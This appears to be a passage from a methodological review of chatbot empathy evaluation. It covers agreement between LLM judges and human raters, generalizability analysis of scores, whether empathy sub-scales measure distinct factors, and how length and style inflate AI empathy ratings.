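*HEART* provides fuller evidence on chatbots. It uses 280 moments from English peer-support dialogues in which someone reveals distress or asks for help, and adds 20 in which the person seeking help is angry or resists it. For each of the 300 moments, 16 models and three people from a pool of 12 each wrote a reply of one to three sentences. Fifteen human raters then chose between pairs of replies, with five raters per pair and 42,000 comparisons overall. Model judges from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families made the same kind of choice, using a five-dimension rubric that the human raters did not see.

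On 1,125 comparisons, the model judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. If either reply is equally likely to win, two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 78.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57. When people and models chose the same reply, their written reasons covered the same themes 68% of the time.

The small gap between 78.7% and 79.5% probably makes the models look better than they are. *HEART* counts people and models as agreeing when the majority of the human raters matches the majority of the model judges. Majorities are steadier than individuals, so if the 79.5% describes individual raters, the models had the easier task. The paper also describes its set-up inconsistently. One diagram shows 18 models and eight human judges, with the human judges using the rubric. If they did use it, the agreement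 would be less impressive.

Agreement fell to 76% on the hostile dialogues and to 61.3% (a kappa of about 0.23) on ambiguous comparisons, where the five human raters had no clear consensus and the model judges' scores were mixed. When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to rate warm but generic replies higher, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." For the bereaved woman, judges like these would tend to rate the reply that could have answered any sad message above the one that mentioned her lunch break.

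The model judges agreed with each other 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people. If each judge matched people's choices 78.7% of the time and made its errors independently, two judges would both match people or both differ from them in 0.787² + 0.213² = 66% of comparisons. Some comparisons are hard for everyone, which could raise agreement somewhat above 66%, but 85.9% suggests that the judges share many of the same preferences.

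Hippocratic AI helped to build the *HEART* benchmark and also makes Polaris 4.0, one of the systems it ranks. Polaris came second overall with a rating of 1604.0, and the paper promotes its speed. Raters did not know which system had written a reply, so they could not knowingly favour Polaris. But the developers chose the dialogues, the length limit and the rubric, and any of these could suit Polaris.

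### Where model judges and people diverge

A larger gap appears in Japanese medical dialogues. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) had four models write 100 short dialogues each between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three Japanese crowdworkers per dialogue scored them from 1 to 5. The table shows the average scores for general empathy.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Gemini's score | People's score | Correlation across dialogues |
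|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | Cannot be calculated |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters | 4.25 | 4.04 | 0.72 |
| LLM-jp, trained on the dataset | 2.47 | 3.27 | 0.61 |
| Swallow, trained on the dataset | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.46 |

Gemini rated GPT-o3-pro three quarters of a point above DeepSeek, while people saw no difference. It gave GPT-o3-pro a perfect 5 in every dialogue, so there was no variation to correlate with people's ratings. Its scores for how well the supporter identified the patient's exact emotion averaged 4.99, and their correlation with people's ratings was 0.16. These results show that Gemini could not separate a strong model's better replies from its worse ones, which anyone comparing current chatbots needs a judge to do. They don't show that Gemini rated at random, because scores this close to the maximum could hardly correlate with anything.

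She and her colleagues looked at the dialogues with the largest disagreements. In these, GPT-o3-pro tended to offer polite, constructive suggestions. In one case it pointed out a patient's mistake and said it was not too late to correct it. Gemini judged such replies flawless, but the human raters wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's frustration first, without adding pressure to improve. The researchers recommend using a judge stronger than the model it grades, but no such judge exists for the strongest model.

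Model judges can also miss differences between groups of people. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of replies about medical diagnoses, human raters gave GPT's replies lower marks for affective empathy when they concerned African women than when they concerned the comparison group. The GPT and Claude judges' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. *The Biased Oracle* considers another explanation, that raters believed African women were owed more empathy and so marked the same replies more strictly. The gap between human and model averages was also larger for prompts on which the human raters disagreed more among themselves.

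### Error or a real difference?

Psychologists who build tests usually treat disagreement between raters as error. Several of these results support that view. Experts agree more than crowdworkers, clear questions produce more agreement than vague ones, and much of the disagreement about interpretations comes from a single expert with a different standard. On this view, better definitions and training would increase agreement, and averaging the ratings would cancel out the remaining noise.

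The opposing view is that people want different things from a reply, so an average hides real variation. The best evidence for this comes from the recipients in the Perceived Empathy data. On the six questions that recipients had also answered, their ratings agreed with the crowdworkers' at a median weighted kappa of 0.33 and with the experts' at 0.11. The experts, who were trained in a theory of good support, were worse than the crowdworkers at predicting how supported the recipients felt. Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated generously to be nice. Recipients mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale. Weighted kappa falls when one group rates lower overall, so strict experts would agree poorly with recipients even if they ranked the replies in nearly the same order.

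Culture could be another source of real differences. *HEART* acknowledges that its dialogues are in English and reflect Western norms of emotional expression. A Japanese patient may hear pressure in a cheerful suggestion that an American would welcome. But neither *HEART* nor *EmplifAI* had raters from two cultures score the same replies, so the contrast between them could equally come from the medical setting, the language or the judge.

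Repeat ratings would help to explain why raters disagree. If one rater gives a reply a 2 in March and again in May, while another gives it a 5 both times, they differ in judgement. If each rater gives it a 2 one time and a 5 the other, the disagreement is noise. None of these studies reports asking a person to rate the same reply twice.

Whether a consistent difference between raters is an error depends on what the scores are meant to measure. A rater who consistently counts advice as an exploration is misapplying EPITOME, and a measure of expressed empathy should correct for that. For perceived empathy, though, a recipient who consistently feels cared for when given advice isn't making an error. In that case, reporting that 60% of recipients felt understood and 25% felt lectured is more useful than reporting an average rating of 3.8.

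### Would the same chatbot get the same score again?

Agreement between raters is only part of repeatability. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published generalizability theory in 1972 to deal with several sources of error at once. Applied to chatbots, it separates differences in overall performance, which a ranking should capture, from other sources of variance in scores. A chatbot may do unusually well in certain scenarios, appeal to a particular judge, do better with one prompt wording than another, or write a better reply on one run than on the next. A harsh judge who lowers every chatbot's score by the same amount adds no error to a ranking.

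The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in average scores that reflects lasting differences between chatbots. With V for variance and S, J, W and R for the numbers of scenarios, judges, prompt wordings and runs:

coefficient = V(chatbot) ÷ (V(chatbot) + error)

error = V(chatbot × scenario) ÷ S + V(chatbot × judge) ÷ J + V(chatbot × wording) ÷ W + V(run) ÷ (S × W × R) + V(rest) ÷ (S × J × W × R)

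Suppose a pilot study with scores from 1 to 5 finds variances of 0.10 for chatbots, 0.30 for chatbot × scenario, 0.05 for chatbot × judge, 0.01 for chatbot × wording, 0.20 for runs and 0.40 for the rest. With 20 scenarios, one judge, one prompt wording and one run per scenario, the error is 0.015 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.105, and the coefficient is 0.10 ÷ 0.205 = 0.49. The table compares this design with three others, all with a single prompt wording. The last column gives the smallest difference between two chatbots that would be statistically significant at the 5% level, 1.96 × √(2 × error).

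| Scenarios | Judges | Runs | Ratings per chatbot | Coefficient | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Four judges rating 20 scenarios each give more reliable scores than one judge rating 200, with less than half as many ratings. With one judge and one wording, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.10 ÷ 0.16 = 0.625, because adding scenarios doesn't reduce the effect of the judge's preference for certain chatbots. None of the four designs is precise enough to distinguish a chatbot that scores 4.2 from one that scores 4.0.

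### Published estimates

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to 350,000 judgments from general benchmarks, none of them about empathy. Nine model judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, differences between systems accounted for only 4.5% of the variance in scores. With a single judge, the coefficient could not exceed 0.60, however many questions were used. When Anand dropped a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, the limit rose to 0.80 on MT-Bench and to between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets of questions. With all nine judges included, the smallest detectable difference for one judge and 30 questions ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across the sets.

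Comparing replies in pairs made the judges far more consistent. The limit for a single judge rose to 0.986, though the comparison covered only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. *HEART* used pairs and randomised the order, so its format is better in this respect than a rubric scored from 1 to 10.

Human raters also disagree. On a collection of machine-written summaries, Anand found that crowdworkers and experts differed over which systems were better much more than model judges did, relative to the real differences between systems. Going from one model judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the consistency coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but accuracy, measured as agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1), rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then levelled off.

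Absolute scores require more caution than rankings, because a harsh judge lowers everyone's score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed three model judges' scores for 141 replies from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, but 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges more than others. In Messing's safety and political examples, ordinary standard errors, which leave out these sources of uncertainty, were 53% to 70% too small. A narrow margin of error on an empathy score, such as 4.2 out of 5, may be too small for the same reason.

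*Stable Personas* (2026), in which language models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms, also found small effects of wording. Wording explained under 1% of the variance in scores, and repeated conversations explained about 7%. These shares were low partly because the assigned personas differed so much that they explained around 90% of the variance. Chatbots that are all designed to be kind differ far less, so the same amount of noise would make up a larger share of the variance in their scores.

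Averages are much steadier than scores for single replies. Contreras compared human and model ratings of 300 replies on several traits other than empathy. The correlations for single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, and averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models improved agreement substantially. Similarly, in the later Lend an Ear experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the gap in overall score predicted whether readers would side with the model judge, but the gap on any one of the six behaviours did not.

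### Repeated runs and long conversations

Few studies have repeated an empathy test often enough to estimate how much results vary between runs. *HEART* has one reply per model, generated with the setting that minimises randomness, so it cannot show how much a second reply would differ. Technical faults can also hide the variation. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests initially returned stored copies of earlier answers for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

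*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models with human cultural norms, sent each model the same prompt 300 times and found that the spread of answers stabilized only after about 190. This is a demanding standard, because the researchers deliberately paired a situation with an emotion that did not fit it, to produce as much variety as possible, and because an average stabilizes sooner than a full distribution.

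When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, users protested that newer models had lost its empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations five times with each of three OpenAI models. A language model scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. The differences were not significant, and the scores stayed flat from the start of the conversations to the end.

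Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change and that users noticed a change in how the models handled risk. The same judge could detect some kinds of difference. When a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis averaged 3.6 in the second and third turns, with a standard deviation of 3.3 between runs, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But empathy scores packed just below 9 may also mean that the judge gives high empathy scores to phrases that all three models use, in which case the scores would stay flat even if users were right that empathy had changed. The judging software belongs to the first author's company, and no human rater checked its scores. The user messages were also scripted in advance and did not respond to what the models wrote.

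A chatbot's style can change over a long conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers instructed three models to be cold and followed them for 100 turns. All three used significantly more empathic language as the conversation went on, drifting back towards their usual manner. A test of only the first few replies would measure how well a model follows its instructions more than how it treats a user in a long conversation.

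Users' ratings suggest another reason to test whole conversations. In the SENSE-7 data, Suh and colleagues found that conversations with at least one poorly rated reply averaged 11.7 turns, versus 9.5 for the others. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail, and a user who gets a poor reply may also keep going to correct it. Either way, an average over single replies would not show how much one poor reply can affect a user's view of the whole conversation.

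## Whether the sub-scores measure separate things

Many empathy instruments report several sub-scores, such as validation, understanding and concern. A developer who sees 4.5 for concern and 3.1 for understanding may conclude that a chatbot is kind but inattentive. That conclusion holds only if the two sub-scores measure different things. Even when raters score each one consistently, both scores can reflect the same overall impression.

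### Factors and halos

Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved qualities, the factors, produce the answers to many questions. With two factors, the model for each question, or item, is:

item score = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + error

Scores and factors are measured in standard deviations from their averages. An item's loading is how much its score rises when the factor rises by one standard deviation. The error term contains noise and anything specific to that item.

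The loadings predict how strongly items correlate. If two items depend only on the same factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If each depends on a different factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the items should correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. In an exploratory analysis, a computer searches for loadings that reproduce the observed correlations. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which items belong to which factor, then check how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones.

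Items can also correlate because of the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every answer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920. A reader touched by "I care about you, and I'm here for you" may also rate that reply highly for understanding, although it mentions nothing the bereaved woman said. The impression then acts like a factor with a high loading on every item. But replies that are good in one way may also tend to be good in others, which would produce the same correlations. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it can't distinguish the halo effect from a real association between qualities of the replies.

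### A scale written for machines

*Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier, Rupp et al., 2024) started from interviews with experts in psychology and human-computer interaction. Most earlier studies of how empathic people find machines had borrowed items from questionnaires about human empathy.

| Step | Participants | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews about empathy in people and machines | 18 experts | 100 |
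| Rating each item's relevance | 8 experts | 45 |
| Group discussion, which removed nine items and added two reworded ones | 6 researchers, including two of the authors | 38 |
| Rating 18 described systems, then exploratory factor analysis | 324 people online | 12 |
| Rating four animated systems, then confirmatory factor analysis | 200 people online | 10 |
| Repeating the confirmatory analysis | 100 people online | 10 |
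| Comparing the scale with other questionnaires | 96 people online | 10 |

The final scale has two factors. Six items measure emotional responsiveness, including whether the system considered the user's mental state, expressed emotions and sympathised. Four measure "understanding and trust", which covers whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it. People answer each item on a slider from 0 to 100.

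The two-factor model fits well with 10 items. The original 12-item version had a root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, of 0.084. This should be below 0.08, so the researchers removed two items. One of them, "The system reacted to my emotions", had the highest loading in the exploratory analysis. In the new sample of 100 people, misfit fell to 0.034, and the comparative fit index was 0.996 out of 1. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96 for emotional responsiveness, 0.87 for understanding and trust, and 0.96 for the whole scale. When 51 people repeated the ratings 12 weeks later, the intraclass correlation for their total scores was 0.94.

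None of these figures shows that the factors are distinct. Alpha can't show whether a scale has one factor or two. A ten-item scale made of two unrelated sets of five items would still have an alpha of about 0.85 if the items within each set correlated at 0.8. The correlation between the two factors, 0.84, is more informative. Based on the published loadings, the item about understanding the user's needs and the item about understanding their goals, which belong to the same factor, should correlate at 0.94 × 0.81 = 0.76. The items about needs and sympathy, which belong to different factors, should correlate almost as strongly, at 0.94 × 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.74. Schmidmaier and colleagues don't report how well a single factor would have fitted the same answers.

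### What the scale's tests could detect

The participants never used any of the systems. In the first round, they read or listened to a story, which took about 75 seconds on average, and imagined being the user. In later rounds, they watched animations of one and a half to two minutes. This gave Schmidmaier and colleagues full control over what each system did, but people may judge a chatbot differently when it is responding to their own problems.

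The systems being compared were also easy to tell apart. In one pair, set in a doctor's waiting room, a robot comforted the user while a kiosk only collected health information. In another, a voice assistant that recognised distress and helped to write a message to a partner was compared with an ordinary messaging app with auto-completion. A scale that can distinguish such different systems may still fail to distinguish two polite chatbots.

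Such contrasts can also inflate the correlation between factors. If the groups were equal in size, the reported effect sizes imply that the type of system, empathic or not, explained about 64% of the variance in emotional responsiveness and 24% of the variance in understanding and trust. That alone would make the two sub-scores correlate at about √(0.64 × 0.24) = 0.39, even if they were unrelated among people who saw the same type of system. The observed overlap is much larger, so the contrasts explain only part of it.

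The scores for one system support keeping the factors apart. An app for recording and analysing board-game moves averaged only 17.7 for emotional responsiveness but about 56 for understanding and trust. (The paper gives the second figure as 37.3, but only about 56 fits its reported total. The researchers may have divided by six items instead of four.) People evidently thought that a program could understand what they wanted without responding to their feelings. Correlations with other questionnaires offer less support. A measure of how well the system and user understood each other's feelings correlated at 0.53 with emotional responsiveness and 0.43 with understanding and trust, while a measure of understanding messages correlated almost equally with both (0.49 and 0.50).

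Schmidmaier and colleagues dropped every negatively worded item while developing the scale. Four had reached the set of 38 items, describing the system as uninterested in the user, egocentric, selfish or purely functional. Without such items, a person who tends to agree with statements gets a high score on both factors, which raises the correlation between them. Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the positive wording may raise scores and that the scale treats empathy as strictly good. An item about the system trying to manipulate the user had already failed the experts' relevance rating. A manipulative chatbot that understood its user's goals, needs and intentions would therefore score well on three of the four items for understanding and trust, and if it also gained the user's trust, it would score well on the fourth.

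That fourth item, "I trusted the system", describes the user's attitude, which can depend on the system's reliability or on worries about surveillance. Some participants expressed such worries about the empathic systems. The item has the lowest loading of the ten (0.60), so its factor explains only about 36% of the variance in the answers, yet the item contributes a tenth of the total score. A company that made its chatbot more dependable could raise its empathy score without changing how it responds to users' feelings.

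### Redundant questions in older schemes

Rating schemes for conversations have a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues, who compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges, also checked how much the questions within each scheme overlap. They used the variance inflation factor:

variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variance in one question's ratings that the scheme's other questions can predict. The result is 1 if they predict none of it, 4 if they predict 75%, and 10 if they predict 90%. A result above 10 therefore means that the other questions fail to predict less than a tenth of the variance, and some of that is noise.

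In the experts' ratings, the value was above 10 for all three EmpatheticDialogues questions and for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions. The overlap in Perceived Empathy makes sense because six of its questions ask about similar feelings, such as being accepted and being affirmed. Averaging those six gives a steadier score for a general impression, but the six scores aren't separate findings. The experts also agreed more on Perceived Empathy than on the other three schemes, with an average weighted kappa of 0.60, so raters can apparently agree well even when the questions don't measure different things.

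The result for EmpatheticDialogues is harder to explain because one of its questions concerns fluency. A reply can be cold and perfectly fluent, so ratings of empathy and relevance shouldn't predict its fluency rating almost completely. A strong halo effect could explain this, as could the method of calculation, which Kumar and colleagues don't describe. Some statistical software leaves out the constant term unless the user adds it, so the average level of the ratings is counted as shared variance. Two unrelated questions that both average 4 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7, would then have a variance inflation factor of about 17. The ratings are public, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, the exact values are less certain than the general finding that many of these questions overlap.

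### The five columns of HEART

The *HEART* benchmark, which compares replies in emotional-support dialogues, publishes five scores for each system. Human alignment means sounding like a thoughtful person, and empathic responsiveness means acknowledging and validating feelings. Attunement means following the specific details and emotional signals in the conversation. Task-following means respecting the supporter's role and safety limits while addressing the person's goals. In the main description, resonance means moving the conversation forward helpfully, but in the judges' rubric it means feeling personally relevant and tailored, which is close to attunement.

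*HEART* describes a factor analysis intended to test whether the five scores reflect one "conversational EQ" or separable skills, but it reports no loadings. The published columns allow a rougher test. The rank correlations below are this reference's own calculation, not a result from *HEART*. For each pair of columns, the calculation ranks the models on both and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks:

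rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For human alignment and task-following, the squared differences for the 16 models add up to 136, so the correlation is 1 − 816 ÷ 4,080 = 0.80. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for the eight models that *HEART* rates above its "Best Human" entry.

| Pair of dimensions | All 16 models | Top eight models |
|---|---|---|
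| Attunement and resonance | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Empathic responsiveness and resonance | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Attunement and task-following | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Human alignment and empathic responsiveness | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Empathic responsiveness and attunement | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Resonance and task-following | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Human alignment and resonance | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Empathic responsiveness and task-following | 0.89 | 0.74 |
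| Human alignment and attunement | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Human alignment and task-following | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Across all 16 models, the five columns give nearly the same ranking, with an average correlation of 0.91. Much of this agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the top eight, the average correlation falls to 0.59, and the rankings for human alignment (sounding human) and attunement are unrelated. For example, GPT-5 is first of the eight on attunement and sixth on human alignment, while GPT-4.1 Mini is last on attunement and third on human alignment. A single score would hide this difference, which matters to a developer choosing between the two models.

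The samples are small. With only eight models, a correlation of zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, and the same two columns correlate at 0.69 among the lower eight models. Correlations also tend to fall when a sample covers a narrower range of scores. The models aren't independent, since 14 of the 16 belong to the GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama families. The LLM judges that scored the dimensions also picked an overall winner for each pair of replies, so their overall impression of a reply may have influenced its dimension scores (a halo effect).

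*HEART* also reports that when people and model judges disagree about which reply is better, one reply often sounds warmer and more human while the other is better attuned and more practical. The model judges tend to weigh the dimensions evenly, whereas people appear to put more weight on attunement and a helpful next step. This pattern would be unexpected if the five dimensions all measured the same quality.

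### Four human facets applied to chatbots

Another approach starts with a structure from human psychology. In *Empathy in action* (2026), Lee, Shin and Yoo asked 200 South Korean users to rate their chatbot, most often ChatGPT, on the four subscales of Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index. They used a version that two researchers had adapted for conversational agents in 2023, with four items per subscale.

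Two of the subscales kept their names but changed their meaning. Fantasy, which used to concern fiction, now means giving imaginative, creative or witty responses. The personal distress items now concern whether the system shows displeasure or instability under pressure, for instance when a user harasses it. Finding four subscales in ratings of chatbots would therefore not show that chatbots have the same four-part empathy as people. Inferring that they do because the subscales share names would be another case of the jingle fallacy.

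Perspective taking and empathic concern, whose meanings changed less, correlated at 0.79 in users' ratings, compared with 0.21 to 0.58 in the studies where people described themselves. After correcting for measurement error, using the scales' alphas of 0.84 and 0.88, the estimated correlation is about 0.92. Users who felt that a chatbot saw things from their perspective nearly always felt that it cared about them. The items encourage this, since one empathic concern item is about whether the chatbot listened carefully and was supportive.

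Personal distress was clearly distinct from the other sub-scores, correlating at only 0.18 with empathic concern and 0.31 with perspective taking. It also had different predictors. Chatbots that seemed emotionally expressive scored higher on perspective taking, fantasy and personal distress, while those that tailored their responses scored higher on perspective taking and concern but lower on distress. Lee and colleagues take this as a warning that emotional language can make a chatbot seem unstable. It is also the study's best evidence that users don't simply give a chatbot the same rating on every item. But users may find it easy to rate distress differently, because the distress items describe unpleasant behaviour and the others describe pleasant behaviour.

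The study's statistical checks supported treating the four subscales as distinct. But its method was designed for prediction, and the researchers set aside the usual measures of overall fit, so they didn't establish that four factors describe the ratings better than two, one for pleasant behaviour and one for unpleasant.

### When learning one empathy task helps with another

In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) looked for separate constructs without using factor analysis. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on each of 18 labelling tasks from nine English datasets. They then adapted each trained model to each of the other 17 tasks and compared it with a model trained only on that second task. If all the labels reflected one quality, training on one task should usually help with the others.

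The researchers report a lack of such transfer. Two of them had rated how finely each task's creators defined empathy and how closely the labels matched that definition. These ratings predicted changes in performance better than the size or similarity of the datasets did. Tasks that directly labelled specific components of empathy improved performance on other tasks more often, and reduced it less often, than tasks with broad labels. One dataset of condolences, for example, uses a broad label. It is based on a theory that an observer can appraise someone's situation along six dimensions, but it combines them into a single empathy rating.

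These results support using precise sub-scores but don't prove that empathy has separate facets. Some of the 18 tasks were only related to empathy, such as naming an emotion or telling the speaker from the listener. The datasets also used different methods. In one, people rated their own reactions to news stories, while in EPITOME outsiders coded the text of replies. Campbell and Fiske would expect measures with such different methods to agree weakly even if both concerned the same construct.

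### A factor that may be model size

Larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything, which complicates factor analysis in a way that doesn't arise with people. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis on general benchmarks, none of them about empathy, Kearns (2025) argues that ordinary factor models ignore the effect of size. From many language models' scores, they produce a dominant factor that looks like a general ability but appears to represent mostly size.

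Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model" in which a language model's size influences a set of underlying capabilities, and those capabilities produce the benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, this structured model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis once its complexity was taken into account, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than a rival method that extends the laws relating size to performance.

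The same problem could affect *HEART*. Llama 3.1 405B scores higher than Llama 3.1 70B on all five dimensions, and a sample full of such pairs would show one strong factor even if the dimensions were quite different skills. Separating out the effect of size would require every model's parameter count, and companies haven't disclosed many of them. Comparing only the top eight models is a crude substitute, but the correlations between dimensions are much lower among those models, as one would expect if general differences between strong and weak models produced much of the overlap.

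### One supportive-reply factor or several facets

The case for a single factor is strong when one judge answers all the questions in one sitting. The two PETS factors correlate at 0.84, most of the Perceived Empathy questions are nearly redundant, and users' ratings on the seven SENSE-7 dimensions were consistent enough for the researchers to average them. On this view, people decide whether a reply is supportive and then answer every question based on that judgement. A single score for supportiveness would be simpler and more reliable than several sub-scores, and it would not imply that anyone had measured understanding separately from concern.

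Defenders of distinct facets can answthat two highly correlated qualities can still be different. People with long arms usually have long legs, but a tailor still has to measure both. The game app recognized users' goals without responding to their feelings, and users in SENSE-7 rated some turns poor on one dimension and good on another. Such cases are uncommon, but they are where sub-scores give a developer information that the total doesn't.

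The published figures allow an estimate of how much one sub-score adds to another. In PETS, 87% of the variance in understanding and trust is repeatable, if alpha is taken as the reliability. Emotional responsiveness accounts for 0.84², or 71%, of that repeatable part. So 0.87 × 0.29, or about 25%, of the variance in understanding and trust is repeatable and not shared with emotional responsiveness. In Lee and colleagues' ratings, the same calculation for perspective taking, with empathic concern as the other sub-score, gives about 13%. The sub-scores therefore add some information, but a small difference between one user's two sub-scores will often be noise.

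More correlations of this kind won't show how much of the overlap comes from a halo effect, but an experiment could. Researchers could write four replies to the bereaved woman, combining warm or plain phrasing with specific or generic content, and have separate groups of readers rate warmth and understanding. If a generic reply scores higher on understanding when only its phrasing is warmer, the understanding score partly reflects a halo effect. If the understanding score changes only with the content, readers can judge understanding separately from warmth, and a sub-score for it is worth reporting.

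## How much of a score is style

When people rate replies without knowing who wrote them, they usually rate AI replies as more empathetic than human ones. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies of this in *AI-Generated Empathy*. In the most common design, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, people and language models answer short descriptions of someone who needs support, and a separate group rates the answers. In a companion paper, *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with a pooled gap (Hedges' g) of 0.54 standard deviations, according to Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would outscore a randomly chosen human reply about 65% of the time.

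The gap looks larger in medicine. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the health professionals. Across the 13 studies with usable data on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 (a slightly different 13), the pooled gap was 0.87 standard deviations (95% CI 0.54 to 1.20), so a chatbot's reply would score higher than a professional's about 73% of the time. Individual results ranged from −0.99, in a dermatology study where doctors scored higher, to 2.08, in a study of replies to patients' complaints. Sampling error explains very little of this spread, so 0.87 is an average of very different effects.

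Both reviews mostly concern empathy as outsiders perceive it. In the medical studies, none of the raters had asked the questions, and 14 of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, usually a single question. Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, also points out that claims of AI superiority rest on third-party ratings of replies to short emotional passages. AI's higher ratings for such replies are well established, but their cause is less clear. One possible cause is style, meaning anything a writer could change without understanding the person better, such as length, layout, order and stock phrases of sympathy.

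### Who wrote the human replies

The best-known medical study, by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a public forum with the answers verified physicians had already posted there. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, as Physician's Weekly reported. Health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathic but 4.6% of the physicians', and Howcroft and colleagues put the gap at 1.91 standard deviations. The physicians were answering strangers for free, and the researchers had not asked them to be comforting.

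Six of the 15 medical studies used questions from public forums, and seven used emails or message logs from medical records. Clinicians wrote to their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two studies. The gaps in those two were 0.48 and −0.99, both below the average. Two studies are too few to establish that knowing the patient helps, but in most of the others the human writer didn't have that knowledge.

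Gueorguieva and colleagues gave their human writers better conditions. They paid 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field to answer 101 Reddit posts as a close friend would. The writers had no length limit and were encouraged to give the best empathic response they could. Their 290 replies averaged 234 words. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 answered the same posts. Then 500 people rated the replies without knowing who had written them, a design taken from *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024). The human replies averaged 3.71 out of 5 and the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, a gap of 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations.

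The AI lead was therefore much smaller when the human writers had pay, time and a reason to be empathic. The two studies also differ in topic, raters and models, so effort may not account for the whole difference. Length can't explain the remaining lead, because Llama 3.1's replies averaged 147 words, 37% fewer than the human writers', and still scored 0.43 points higher.

### What length does to ratings

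Harvard Health's *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* criticized the study by Ayers and colleagues on the grounds that longer answers may simply look more patient or concerned. One of the medical studies compared full and brief ChatGPT answers to questions about breast reconstruction with answers from surgeons and other clinicians. Medical students rated the full answers as significantly more empathic than the clinicians', but the difference between the brief answers and the clinicians' was not significant (P = 0.125). This is only rough evidence about length, because a shorter answer may also contain less sympathy or useful detail, and the study was too imprecise to show that the brief answers and the clinicians' were equally empathic.

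Length seems to matter most when replies are very short. A two-line answer can seem curt, but readers may hardly notice the difference between 150 and 250 words. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and AI replies 1,471. Raters were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but length made no reliable difference among the AI replies, which were nearly all long. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, patients rated length on a scale where 3 was ideal. They gave physicians' replies 2.4 for length (too short) and 3.2 for empathy, and the model's replies 3.4 for length (slightly too long) and 4.1 for empathy.

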